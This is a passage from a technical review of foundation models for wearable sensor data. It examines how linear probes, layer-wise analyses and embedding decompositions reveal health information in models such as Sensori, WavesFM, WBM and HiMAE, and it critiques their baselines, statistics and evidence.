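| Age (correlation) | 0.837 | 0.765 | 0.846 | 0.677 |
| Body mass index (correlation) | 0.733 | 0.511 | 0.710 | 0.596 |
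| Smoking, with age, sex and body mass index as extra inputs (AUC) | 0.833 | not tested | 0.913 | 0.844 |

For comparison, the same kind of linear model fitted to just the mean and spread of acceleration reached an AUC of only 0.536 to 0.635 for sex, and correlations of 0.291 to 0.427 for age and 0.092 to 0.283 for body mass index. Men and women evidently move about the same amount but in very different ways. The probe does not show what the differences are, though they could include gait, arm length and daily routine.

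Constant errors don't affect either measure in the table. If the probe overestimated the age of every Chinese participant by ten years, the correlation would stay the same. The results therefore show that the ranking of people transfers between countries, but not that the estimates do. Some of the drops can be explained by differences between the datasets. Only 6.5% of the Chinese participants were obese, compared with 19.7% in UK Biobank, and a narrower range of body mass index lowers a correlation even when the errors are no larger. NHANES participants also wore a different device, on the other wrist.

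Embeddings also improved predictions of smoking, regular drinking and self-rated health in all three cohorts that recorded them, compared with using age, sex and body mass index alone or those three plus acceleration statistics. For physical function, the team fitted new probes within each survey, again with age, sex and body mass index as extra inputs. The AUC was 0.885 for difficulty walking 100 yards in ELSA and 0.852 for difficulty walking between rooms in NHANES. It was 0.828 for both difficulty preparing meals and difficulty attending social events. The team takes the last two results as evidence that the signal extends beyond mobility. However, someone who can hardly walk will also struggle to go out or stand at a stove, so the probes may be using the same signal for all these tasks.

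Some successes show only that the embedding preserves a known summary of its input. Probes recovered the daily step count with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95, but an algorithm had computed the step counts from the same accelerometer recordings. The embedding doesn't preserve all such summaries equally well, since the correlation for the time taken to fall asleep was only about 0.4.

### Disease predictions, and the labels behind them

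Sensori's disease tests used only UK Biobank data. The baseline model used age, sex, body mass index, ethnic background, smoking and alcohol consumption. Adding the movement embeddings significantly improved the detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions and worsened it for three. It also improved the prediction of 26 of 87 conditions diagnosed within six years after the recording, and worsened it for none. The measure for these future conditions was the C-index, which resembles the AUC but accounts for when people fall ill.

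| Category | Existing conditions improved | Future conditions improved |
|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 9 of 11 | 3 of 7 |
| Psychiatric | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Musculoskeletal | 12 of 21 | 6 of 19 |
| Respiratory | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Cardiovascular | 13 of 35 | 4 of 31 |
| Endocrine | 3 of 10 | 2 of 8 |

The largest gains in AUC for existing disease were 0.242 for multiple sclerosis, 0.240 for essential tremor, 0.223 for Parkinson's disease, 0.220 for schizophrenia and related disorders, and 0.199 for bipolar disorder. For future disease, the C-index rose most for Parkinson's disease (0.172) and essential tremor (0.171), followed by a slipped vertebra, depression and alcohol problems. Neurological diseases lead the list, probably because several of them change movement directly. Heart and hormonal diseases usually affect arm movement less, and age and body mass index already predict many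 of them.

The paper's headline median gains, 0.060 for existing conditions and 0.064 for future ones, cover only the conditions that improved significantly. Across all conditions, the medians are 0.036 and 0.021. The team counted a difference as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If there were no real effects, that rule would still produce two or three false improvements and as many false losses across the 102 comparisons. The three observed losses are about what chance would produce, but the 52 improvements are far more.

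Some of the largest gains are also based on few patients. The study included conditions with as few as 60 cases in the whole of UK Biobank, and the test set contains only about a fifth of the participants. UK Biobank had 224 people with an existing diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, so perhaps 40 were in the test set, and the confidence interval for that gain is therefore wide, from 0.143 to 0.298. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also be detecting undiagnosed disease rather than the risk of future disease. They excluded diagnoses made in the first six months, but Parkinson's disease can develop for years before a doctor recognises it.

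These gains do not show what self-supervision alone stored in the embeddings, because the team fine-tuned the model on doctors' diagnoses before fitting the disease probes. They kept the convolutional layers fixed, retrained the transformer to predict disease in six organ systems, and computed new embeddings. The probes for age, sex, smoking and physical function used the original embeddings from self-supervised training.

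A pilot comparison gives a partial estimate of how much the self-supervised training contributed. For each of six common diseases, the team fine-tuned one version from the pretrained transformer and another from a transformer with random weights. Pretraining the transformer raised the average AUC from 0.673 to 0.691, but both versions kept the pretrained convolutional layers and both learned from disease labels. A full answer would require running the same disease probes on the original embeddings, and the paper does not report those results.

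### Adding the pulse and whole weeks of behaviour

Two other models offer cleaner evidence on disease because their developers kept the encoders frozen. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, combined pulse and movement signals in *WavesFM*. One encoder turns 15 seconds of both signals into an embedding. They trained it with participant-level contrastive learning on 6.8 million hours of data from 324,000 people. A second encoder takes a week of these embeddings, averaged over five-minute intervals. They trained it to fill in hidden intervals, using 61,200 week-long recordings from about 10,000 people.

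The group then fitted probes for 58 yes-or-no labels in a separate study of 11,736 participants, who had reported their own conditions, medicines and habits. They compared WavesFM with two baselines built from parts of the same system. One averaged the 15-second embeddings. The other kept the week-long encoder but replaced its learned embeddings with hand-made features, such as heart rate, heart rate variability and measures of motion. The mean AUC was 0.767 for WavesFM, 0.750 for the averaged embeddings and 0.729 for the hand-made features. WavesFM outperformed the averaged embeddings on 46 of the 58 labels and the hand-made features on 52.

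The gains for individual targets are more informative than the means. Compared with hand-made features, the AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.928 for obesity and from 0.691 to 0.801 for the use of calcium channel blockers, drugs that relax the arteries. Cao and colleagues point out that both affect the shape of the pulse wave, which heart rate and motion features do not capture. Compared with simple averaging, the largest gain was for frequent drinking, from 0.661 to 0.833, which they link to disrupted sleep and daily rhythm. These explanations are plausible, but the probes do not test them. All versions also beat a model that used only age, sex and body mass index. This shows that the embeddings contain other information, but not how much they would add to those three facts, which Sensori's disease tests measured.

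In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained Apple's behavioural model, WBM, on 27 quantities that the watch and phone had already calculated, including step count, resting heart rate, walking speed and estimated fitness. Each input is a week of hourly values, with markers for missing data, and training again matched weeks from the same person. The data comprised 15.1 million weeks from 161,855 people in the Heart and Movement Study.

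The baseline was fairly strong, with the weekly mean and standard deviation of all 27 quantities, plus age, sex and body mass index. WBM's embeddings did better on 39 of 47 questions about medical history and medication, 30 of them significantly, but the median gain in those 39 was only 0.017. The gains were much larger where the timing of events within a week matters. WBM's embeddings explained 59% of the variance in sleep duration, compared with 10% for the baseline, because a weekly average can't show when the hours of inactivity occurred.

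| Probe target | Weekly statistics | WBM | Apple's pulse model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average error, years) | 7.89 | 3.67 | 2.89 | 2.46 |
| Diabetes, from blood tests (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Pregnancy (AUC) | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Respiratory infection (AUC) | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Sleep duration (variance explained) | 0.104 | 0.590 | 0.110 | 0.601 |

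The pulse model did better than WBM on 29 of the 47 history and medication questions, and the two combined did best on 42. Combining them raised the AUC for pregnancy by about 0.05, which suggests that they encode partly different information. For diabetes, adding WBM to the pulse model did not improve the result. The sleep result partly reflects sampling, because the watch records the pulse wave only a few times a day, while WBM's hourly data cover the whole night.

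Erturk and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the age and sex results. Some of the 27 quantities come from algorithms that take the wearer's age and sex as inputs. The AUC of 0.999 for sex may therefore partly reflect information that the user typed into the phone, and a probe cannot separate this from what the sensors detected.

### Comparisons with hand-made features

Simpler methods look better in benchmarks that test several models on the same people. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released data from 11,894 users of a Stanford health app and defined 32 prediction tasks. They trained their own versions of WBM and of LSM-2, the successor to Google's LSM, and fitted probes to the frozen embeddings. The main alternative with hand-made features was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It used 495 features describing activity, sleep and daily rhythm. The reference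 was a linear model that used the mean and standard deviation of the hourly data plus age, sex and body mass index.

A skill score gives the average percentage by which a method reduces the error of a linear reference model. LSM-2 scored 16.5, XGBoost 12.3 and WBM 5.3. XGBoost scored higher than LSM-2 on age and sex (47.1 against 41.1) but lower on vital signs and blood markers. No method beat the reference model on medical conditions, where LSM-2 scored −1.3 and XGBoost −1.8, with confidence intervals that include zero.

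That last comparison was uneven because only the reference model received age, sex and body mass index directly. These are strong predictors of disease, and the embeddings had to make up for their absence before they could show any gain. A fairer reading is that the embeddings roughly matched those three facts plus simple statistics. WBM also needs a week with enough wear time. In the 62.7% of cases without one, Schuetz and colleagues used the reference model's prediction instead, which pulled WBM's score towards zero. LSM-2 still did better than WBM on the remaining cases. Their version of WBM was also trained on far less data than Apple's, so its score is weak evidence of how well the original would perform.

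*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pretrained models with traditional methods on 23 tasks that use pulse recordings. Four of the models were specialists trained on pulse recordings, and four were general models trained on time series from many fields, such as weather, traffic and finance. Counting ties for first place as fractions of a win, the specialists won 10 tasks, the general models 7.5 and the traditional methods 5.5. These counts come from retraining each network in full for each task, so they don't show how well frozen embeddings perform. The traditional group also included small neural networks trained on the raw wave, so not all of its wins came from hand-made features.

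The margin between specialist models and traditional methods varied widely. For heart rate in PPG-DaLiA, the best specialist had an average error of 5.9 beats per minute and the best traditional method 24.3. For systolic blood pressure in another data set, a linear model with hand-made features had an error of 15.27 mmHg and the best specialist 15.31, a negligible difference. When Kataria and colleagues froze the encoders of four model families, specialists gave the best result on 8 of 11 vital-sign targets but on only about a quarter of the blood-chemistry targets. For several laboratory values in stable patients, repeating the patient's previous result was more accurate than any of the pulse models.

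### When simple summaries win

In *Beyond the Clinic*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that learned embeddings did clearly worse than simple summaries at predicting new diagnoses of ten conditions, including diabetes, depression and heart failure. They used Fitbit data from the American *All of Us* research programme, taking daily values of activity, heart rate and sleep over 180 days for each participant. They reduced these to 221 statistics, such as means, extremes and trends. They also passed the same values through MOMENT, a general time-series model, to get an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier then made predictions from either the statistics or the embedding.

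MOMENT's AUC was 0.044 lower on average. The gap was largest for depression, where the summaries reached 0.797 and the embeddings 0.671. When each method used wearable data alone, the article's detailed results show MOMENT slightly ahead on high blood pressure (0.812 against 0.807) and acid reflux (0.792 against 0.767), although the article states that MOMENT did worse on all ten outcomes.

This seems to contradict Sensori, whose embeddings beat hand-made features. The two studies differ in several ways, though, and each difference favours Sensori.

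The input probably matters most. Sensori takes in ten readings a second, so step counts and sleep totals leave out most of what is in its data, and a learned encoder can recover some of it. MOMENT received only one value per day for each quantity, which doesn't preserve tremor, gait or patterns within the day. It could add only patterns across days to what the statistics already captured. OpenMHC offers some support for this explanation. When LSM-2 was given hourly instead of minute-level data and trained on the same smaller group of people as WBM, its skill score fell from 16.6 to 4.5. OpenMHC found that the coarser input accounted for most of the drop.

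MOMENT had also never been trained on this kind of signal. Kataria and colleagues found that its frozen features predicted health from pulse waves no better than features from the same network with random weights. The median difference in explained variance was 0.005, and its confidence interval included zero. Their test used pulse waves rather than daily Fitbit values, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. In OpenMHC, two other general time-series models scored below the linear reference, even after fine-tuning on wearable data.

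The number of participants matters too. The depression classifier learned from 1,943 people, only about 235 of whom developed the condition. With so few cases, it is much harder to weight 1,024 inputs well than 221. Sensori's probes used data from tens of thousands of people, and its disease embeddings also benefited from fine-tuning on diagnoses.

Finally, the baselines were not equally strong. Sensori's most striking margins are over a baseline of just two numbers, the mean and spread of acceleration. Its developers also tested a fuller set of activity, step and sleep measures, both daily and hour by hour. Across ten self-reported aspects of health in UK Biobank, this set raised the mean AUC by 0.026 over the two numbers, and the embeddings raised it by 0.048, an advantage of about 0.02 over good hand-made features. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, but together the results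 suggest that good summaries are a strong baseline and that an encoder trained on detailed wrist data improves on them modestly.

### The limits of probing

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the embedding. A linear classifier with $k$ adjustable weights can usually separate up to about $2k$ people perfectly, even if their labels are assigned by coin toss. A probe on MOMENT's embeddings has 1,025 weights including the constant, so it could probably have fitted random labels for all 1,943 people in the depression training set. A probe on the 221 statistics could do so for only about 440. Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights, and they detect what remains by testing on new people. An oversized probe is therefore more likely to score too low than too high, which makes a rich embedding look poor. Kataria and colleagues found that a fixed penalty misranked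 pretrained features against random ones when training data were scarce, so they tuned the penalty for each task.

A low linear-probe score doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the information, because the embedding may encode it nonlinearly. Higher accuracy after retraining the encoder doesn't prove that the original embedding contained the information, either. Chronos-2, a general model, identified people from their pulse with 31% accuracy when frozen and 88% after full retraining, but the retrained network may have extracted information from the raw pulse wave that the original embedding had lost.

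High scores need a control as well, because an untrained network can also produce useful features. Its random filters mix up the signal without destroying it, so a probe may still recover heart rate or amplitude. Comparing the trained encoder with the same network at random weights shows how much training contributed. In Kataria and colleagues' tests on informative tasks, pretraining on pulse data typically raised explained variance by 0.06 to 0.11 over random weights. Sensori's only such comparison is in the pilot for its fine-tuned disease model, so it is unclear how well an untrained encoder would have predicted sex or age.

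When a disease is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its results are respectable. About 0.2% of UK Biobank's participants had a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease at the time of the recording. Suppose a probe catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 160 of the 200 patients and 9,980 others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The OpenMHC paper scores yes-or-no outcomes with a measure that accounts for the share of correct alarms, while the Sensori and WavesFM papers rely mainly on AUC.

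Training on such data usually requires reweighting. Sensori gave the two classes equal total weight, which at this prevalence makes each patient count for about 500 people without the disease. This keeps the probe from labeling nearly everyone healthy, but one wrong diagnosis then has as much influence as about 500 correct healthy labels. The probe's outputs also no longer match a person's actual risk.

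How impressive an embedding's result looks depends on the baseline. Sensori's AUC of 0.996 for sex is far above the 0.54 to 0.64 from its two acceleration statistics, but in Apple's behavioural study, simple weekly statistics already reached 0.931, perhaps partly because of the leaked inputs. A useful baseline contains the information a doctor or a simple algorithm would already have, and both sides of the comparison should receive it. Even then, a gain shows only that the embedding helps with prediction. The gain may come from the disease itself or from something that accompanies it.

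Even with these precautions, a probe can show that information is readable from an embedding but not that a downstream model uses it. Giving that model known facts as separate inputs can make its reliance on them harder to see. Suppose a disease model receives sex directly, as $x$, along with an embedding from which a linear combination $s$ gives almost the same value. The scores $x$ and $0.5x + 0.5s$ are then practically identical. A penalty on squared weights favours the second, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ is less than $1^2 = 1$, if we measure the weight on $s$ in the same units. Anyone who inspected only the weight on $x$ would conclude that the model relies on sex half as much as it does.

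## Which layers and time scales carry health information

Most of the probes described so far use an encoder's final output, but researchers can also fit a separate probe to the output of each intermediate layer. In a convolutional network, this may help show which time scales carry health information, because each layer responds to stretches of signal of a known length. If a disease is easiest to predict from a layer that covers a fifth of a second, it probably affects the shape of the pulse wave. If a layer that covers several seconds works better, the rhythm may matter more.

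### How much signal a layer can see

A network unit's receptive field is the stretch of input that can influence it. In a convolutional layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of a few neighbouring values, for example five. A first-layer unit then depends on five samples. A second-layer unit combines five first-layer units centred on different points, so it depends on a longer stretch of input.

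The receptive field grows faster when layers also lower the resolution. A layer with a stride of 2 computes an output only at every second position. Its neighbouring outputs lie twice as far apart in the original signal, so the next layer's five inputs span twice the distance. If each unit has $k$ inputs and layer $i$ has stride $s_i$, the receptive field of layer $d$ is

$$R_d = R_{d-1} + (k-1)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1} s_i .$$

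*HiMAE* (Lee, Tanade and colleagues, 2025) describes a pulse model from Samsung that illustrates this growth. Its encoder has five levels of two convolutional layers each, and the first layer of each level halves the resolution. With $k = 5$, the first layer covers 5 samples. The second adds 4 steps of 2 samples, for a total of 13. The third adds another 8, for 21, and the fourth adds 4 steps of 4, for 37. The last three levels end at 85, 181 and 373 samples, each covering slightly more than twice as much as the level before.

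### How Samsung trained and probed HiMAE

HiMAE tests the "resolution hypothesis" that different health outcomes depend on patterns at different time scales. The model was trained on about 80,000 hours of PPG from 47,644 people, cut into 10-second windows at 100 samples a second. Software discarded noisy windows and kept only fluctuations between 0.5 and 8 cycles a second.

Training used masked reconstruction, which split each window of 1,000 samples into 200 patches of 0.05 seconds and hid 160 of them, sometimes scattered and sometimes in unbroken runs that imitate a sensor dropout. The encoder compressed the remaining signal level by level, and a decoder reconstructed the full signal. Skip connections passed the output of each encoder level directly to the matching decoder level. The decoder could therefore get fine detail from the shallow levels, and the deepest level had little need to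 carry it.

The researchers then froze the encoder and fitted a separate linear probe to each level for 12 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks covered high blood pressure (in the laboratory and in daily life), premature ventricular contractions (PVCs, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart), five blood tests and four sleep stages. On the project's web page, Lee and colleagues predict that shallow levels will do best if a label depends on the fine shape of the wave, and deep levels if it depends on slow trends.

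The levels' embeddings hardly differ in size, because each level halves the number of time positions and doubles the number of values at each position. A larger embedding can give a probe an advantage, so this similarity makes the levels easier to compare fairly.

| Level | Receptive field | Numbers per window | AUC for PVCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 s | 16 × 500 = 8,000 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.37 s | 32 × 250 = 8,000 | 0.72 |
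| 3 | 0.85 s | 64 × 125 = 8,000 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.81 s | 128 × 63 = 8,064 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3.73 s | 256 × 32 = 8,192 | 0.80 |

Every probe received its level's output for the full ten-second window, but the level-1 output covered the window only in short pieces. The level-1 probe could add these pieces up, for instance to estimate how often the signal rises steeply. It could not easily compute the gap between two beats at arbitrary positions, because that requires combining the pieces nonlinearly.

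### Where the tasks peak

The PVC results fit the hypothesis reasonably well. A pause often follows a premature beat, so uneven spacing between beats is its clearest sign. At 60 beats per minute, level 4 is the first whose units can cover more than one full interval between beats, and the AUC stops rising there. But level 1 already reaches an AUC of 0.73, and its margin over chance is more than three quarters of the best level's. Premature beats also tend to pump less blood, and the resulting weak pulse may be detectable in very short stretches of signal.

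Lee and colleagues contradict themselves on the other tasks. In the main text of the conference version, cardiovascular and sleep tasks peak at the deeper levels and blood tests at the shallower ones. In an appendix, PVCs and high blood pressure do best at finer levels and blood tests at coarser ones. The PVC figures agree with the main text, but the rest of the mapping between tasks and levels is unclear, even though this mapping is the paper's central finding about physiology.

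The main text's explanation, that the late peaks arise because cardiovascular disease and sleep change gradually over long periods, is also doubtful. High blood pressure develops over years and a sleep stage usually lasts minutes, but the deepest level covers less than four seconds at a time, so it can't be detecting the gradual change itself.

### Are the differences larger than the noise?

The reported 95% confidence interval for the model's AUC on PVCs is ±0.014. If the interval is similar at each level, the rises from level 2 to level 4 are probably real and the small dip at level 2 may be chance. PVCs are the best case, though, with about 480,000 labelled segments, while the five blood tests have between 1,010 and 2,712 each.

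The reported intervals for the blood tests look too narrow. For haemoglobin, the AUC is 0.562 with an interval of ±0.013, based on 249 segments with high values and 1,075 with low ones. When an AUC is close to 0.5, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1325}{12 \times 249 \times 1075}} \approx 0.020,$$

so the interval should be about ±0.04, even if every segment came from a different person and all of them served as test data.

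One of the five levels will score highest even if all are equally good. If their errors were independent, the best and worst haemoglobin probes would differ by about 0.05 in AUC on average by chance. The actual chance difference is smaller because the levels share the same recordings, but the output of the published probing code doesn't show how much smaller, since it includes only the average AUC at each level and no measure of uncertainty.

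The same code doesn't ensure that the training and test data come from different people, so some probes may just be recognising the wearer, although the researchers describe the sleep data as split by person. The probe for A1C, a measure of long-term blood sugar, may also overfit because it has about 8,000 weights and only 808 training segments. "Abnormal" means the top quarter of values and "normal" the bottom quarter, which for haemoglobin puts people with anaemia in the normal group.

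A related Samsung study suggests that such results can vary widely between test sets. Thukral, Tanade and colleagues (2026), in *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models*, split each pulse signal into frequency bands and trained a model to fill in hidden parts of them. Across five test sets, its AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.88 for potassium, from 0.42 to 0.93 for white blood cells and from 0.78 to 0.91 for PVCs. Its mean AUC over 14 tasks was 0.667, compared with 0.655 for a model of the same size trained on the raw wave. This small gain is weak support for the resolution hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it, because a network can learn to separate time scales by itself.

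### Time scale or depth

Even a reliable peak at one level of HiMAE could reflect either that level's time scale or the complexity of the functions it can compute. Deeper levels have longer receptive fields, but their output has also passed through more convolutional layers (ten at level 5, compared with two at level 1), so they can compute more complicated functions of the signal.

Lee and colleagues compared HiMAE with a transformer that has no such hierarchy. Each of its layers can draw on the entire ten seconds, so the layers do not correspond to time scales. The AUC still varied from layer to layer, and usually peaked in the middle or at a later layer that depended on the task. The researchers contrast this irregular pattern with HiMAE's more orderly one. But if tasks peak at different layers even in a network whose layers do not correspond to time scales, different peaks in HiMAE are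 weak evidence that time scale is the cause. *Layer by Layer* reports a similar pattern in language models, where intermediate layers often gave better results than the final one across 32 text tasks.

The transformer also did better than HiMAE on A1C, with an AUC of 0.796 against 0.701, although its confidence interval was wide (±0.065). The paper's main text lists A1C among the tasks that depend on fine time scales, so one might have expected HiMAE, which separates those scales, to do better.

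As another check, the researchers retrained HiMAE with four levels instead of five. The peaks mostly stayed where they were, so they don't seem to depend on how close a level is to the end of the encoder. However, levels 1 to 4 have the same depth and receptive field in both versions, so this check can't separate the effects of depth and receptive field.

Retraining the model on the same signals at 200 samples a second would be a stronger test. Each level would then cover half as much time, so a peak caused by time scale should move about one level deeper, while a peak caused by depth should stay at the same level. Changing the number of inputs per unit would also work. The researchers trained such versions, but they compared them on how well they filled in hidden signal and did not report probes for each level.

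### Blood pressure

None of the models could estimate blood pressure usefully. In the October 2025 preprint, Lee and colleagues found that every model they tested had average errors of around 10 mmHg for both systolic and diastolic pressure, in the laboratory and in daily life. Retraining HiMAE on blood pressure labels helped, but some errors still exceeded 20 mmHg. The conference version omits this experiment.

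Thukral and colleagues got much the same result. Six models' errors in estimating systolic pressure in daily life ranged from 11.61 to 11.82 mmHg. If pressures in the group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14.5 mmHg, which is plausible for a mixed group of adults, always guessing the average would give an error of about 11.6 mmHg. The models may therefore have learned almost nothing about individual pressures.

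HiMAE's yes-or-no test for high blood pressure is easier because the researchers excluded people within 8 mmHg of the threshold. The AUC was still only about 0.65, so any peak in performance at a particular level is based on a weak signal.

### What a ten-second window leaves out

HiMAE can compare time scales only within its ten-second window, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Their filter narrows the range further by largely removing slow waves, such as the 0.25 cycles a second produced by breathing 15 times a minute, although breathing also affects the height and timing of the beats. HiMAE's results therefore can't show whether a disease would be easier to predict from longer recordings, such as the day-long ones that Sensori uses or the weeks-long ones that WavesFM uses.

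Common measures of pulse variability need different lengths of signal. According to earlier research cited in *RAE-PPG* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), RMSSD needs roughly 30 to 60 seconds, pNN50 (the share of successive beat intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds) needs roughly 60 to 90 seconds, and the strength of slow fluctuations in heart rate needs roughly one to two minutes.

This group, at Korea University, trained one transformer in three stages, on 10-second, 30-second and then 240-second inputs. The recordings came from hospital patients, many of them in surgery, rather than from people wearing watches. Software calculated 16 standard pulse features from the unlabelled signal, and the group trained the encoder so that a linear model could predict these features from its output. The first stage used nine features, including pulse rate and wave shape. The second added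 the delay of the reflected wave and RMSSD, and the third added the other five, including pNN50.

Each training stage updated only a new group of weights, to avoid overwriting what earlier stages had learned. The researchers then fitted new probes to the finished encoder and measured the gain, $1 - E_{\text{probe}}/E_0$, where $E_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's error and $E_0$ is the error from always guessing a feature's median. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the median.

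| Features | 10 s input | 30 s input | 240 s input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the 10 s stage | 0.838 | 0.830 | – |
| Two from the 30 s stage | 0.611 | 0.898 | 0.666 |
| Five from the 240 s stage | – | 0.579 | 0.755 |

Unlike HiMAE's evidence, this comes from targets with known definitions and recordings that actually differ in length. Longer inputs clearly help with the slower features. But the gain of 0.611 shows that ten seconds of data already contain a good deal of information about features calculated over 20 or 30 seconds, probably because people whose beats vary a lot in one stretch tend to have variable beats in the next. A HiMAE probe could also succeed by using a short-term proxy for a slower process.

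The table also shows that an embedding of a longer recording can lose information. The encoder divides any input into 64 pieces, so each piece lasts about 0.16 seconds for a 10-second input and 3.75 seconds for a 240-second one. The gain for the two 30-second features fell from 0.898 to 0.666 with the longest input, and to 0.534 in a version whose later training did not include the earlier targets.

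The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about time scales. Training directly rewarded the encoder for making these features readable, so their recovery is little evidence of what a model like HiMAE or Apple's would encode without that reward. A row also doesn't isolate the effect of input length, because a 240-second input activates weights that learned to predict the third-stage features and a 30-second input does not.

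Lee, Lee and colleagues found that longer recordings had mixed effects on health predictions. A longer input improved the result in 6 of 11 comparisons, including for three measures of disturbed sleep, but emotional arousal was easiest to detect from 30 seconds of data. They could confirm in only two of eight cases that inputs longer than a task's reference length did no appreciable harm. These comparisons are stronger evidence than HiMAE's peaks that tasks need different time scales, because the group kept participants separate, corrected for multiple testing and set the margin for harm in advance.

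The group also examined 33 links between a type of pulse feature and a prediction task, drawn from earlier studies. For each link, they tested whether the features predicted the outcome better than features reassigned from other participants, using both directly calculated values and values decoded from the embeddings. Both versions passed for eight of nine links involving wave shape and timing, but for only two of eight involving beat-to-beat variability. Small test groups may explain some of these failures. Even the directly calculated variability features passed in only two cases, so the encoder can't be the main reason these slower features predicted so little.

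## Splitting embeddings into components and testing them against health conditions

The 256 numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything individually, so Katuwal and colleagues at Apple split embeddings into components. They did this without using any labels, and only then checked which health conditions were associated with each component. A linear probe, by contrast, starts from a known attribute, such as age, and tests whether the embedding can predict it. If a component responds to one condition and little else, researchers could name it, compare it between models or remove it.

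### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for age and the second for body weight. Someone high on age and average on weight has the embedding (2, 0), and someone average on age and high on weight has (0, 2). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves the first person to (1.41, 1.41) and the second to (−1.41, 1.41). The second coordinate is now 1.41 for both, so it no longer distinguishes them, and each coordinate depends on both age and weight. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation like this to show that coordinates can mix features without losing information. The age and weight directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original numbers.

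Apple's contrastive training does little to favor the unrotated embedding over a rotated one. InfoNCE depends on cosine similarities and KoLeo on distances, and a rotation changes neither. Apple computes both after the projection head, whose first step takes weighted sums of the 256 numbers, and those weights can undo any rotation of the embedding. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that typical activation functions treat each number separately, which makes the axes special. Some coordinates may therefore line up with a single attribute, but nothing guarantees it.

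A network can also pack more features into an embedding than the embedding has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this to explain why some artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the strengths of all three features exactly. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the embedding is the same as if none were active.

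Larger spaces have room for many more directions with little overlap. If $d$ directions share $m$ dimensions, the largest cosine similarity between any two, ignoring sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}},$$

which is only 0.054 for 1,000 directions in 256 dimensions. Overlap does the least harm when features are rarely active together. In wearable data, that might suit an unusual heart rhythm, but everyone has an age and a weight.

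### Concepts as directions

Decomposition methods like Apple's rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in its embedding space. In symbols,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly concept $j$ is present in the input $x$ and $w_j$ is its direction. The idea owes much to work on word embeddings, in which subtracting "queen" from "king" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man".

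*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have undermined the strong version. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a recurrent network used concentric layers to store the positions of items in a sequence. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted as one of the features that are not directions. The survey therefore proposes testing one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and data.

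A probe's accuracy can depend on how a feature is defined. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than colour. Clinical categories could similarly be a poor match for the features learned by a pulse encoder trained to recognise people.

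Most of this evidence comes from language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for them, but that straight directions approximate many features well enough to be useful. That is a reasonable working assumption for wearables too, but time of day is cyclical, so an encoder might represent it as a circle. Averaging a person's recordings from around the clock would then give a point closer to the circle's centre, so Apple's averages may look more linear than the encoder's output for single minutes.

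### Three encoders and 30,000 people

Katuwal and colleagues studied three encoders that Apple had trained separately. Two process the pulse signal, one with an EfficientNet-style convolutional network and the other with a transformer. The third is a transformer trained on accelerometer data alone, without distillation from a pulse encoder. Apple trained each encoder on about 20 million minutes of data from the same roughly 172,000 people in the Heart and Movement Study.

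The analysis used another 30,000 participants, each represented by one averaged embedding from each encoder. The researchers fitted the decompositions and classifiers on 80% of these people and calculated all reported results on the remaining 6,000.

If $H$ is the table of embeddings, with one row per person and 256 columns, each decomposition has the form

$$H \approx Z S^\top .$$

Each column of $S$ is a component, a fixed direction in embedding space. Each row of $Z$ holds one person's activations, the amounts of each component needed to rebuild that person's embedding. For the two people in the rotated example,

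$$\begin{pmatrix}1.41 & 1.41\\ -1.41 & 1.41\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.71 & 0.71\\ -0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the last matrix are the directions for age and weight, and the activations in the middle matrix are the original, readable numbers.

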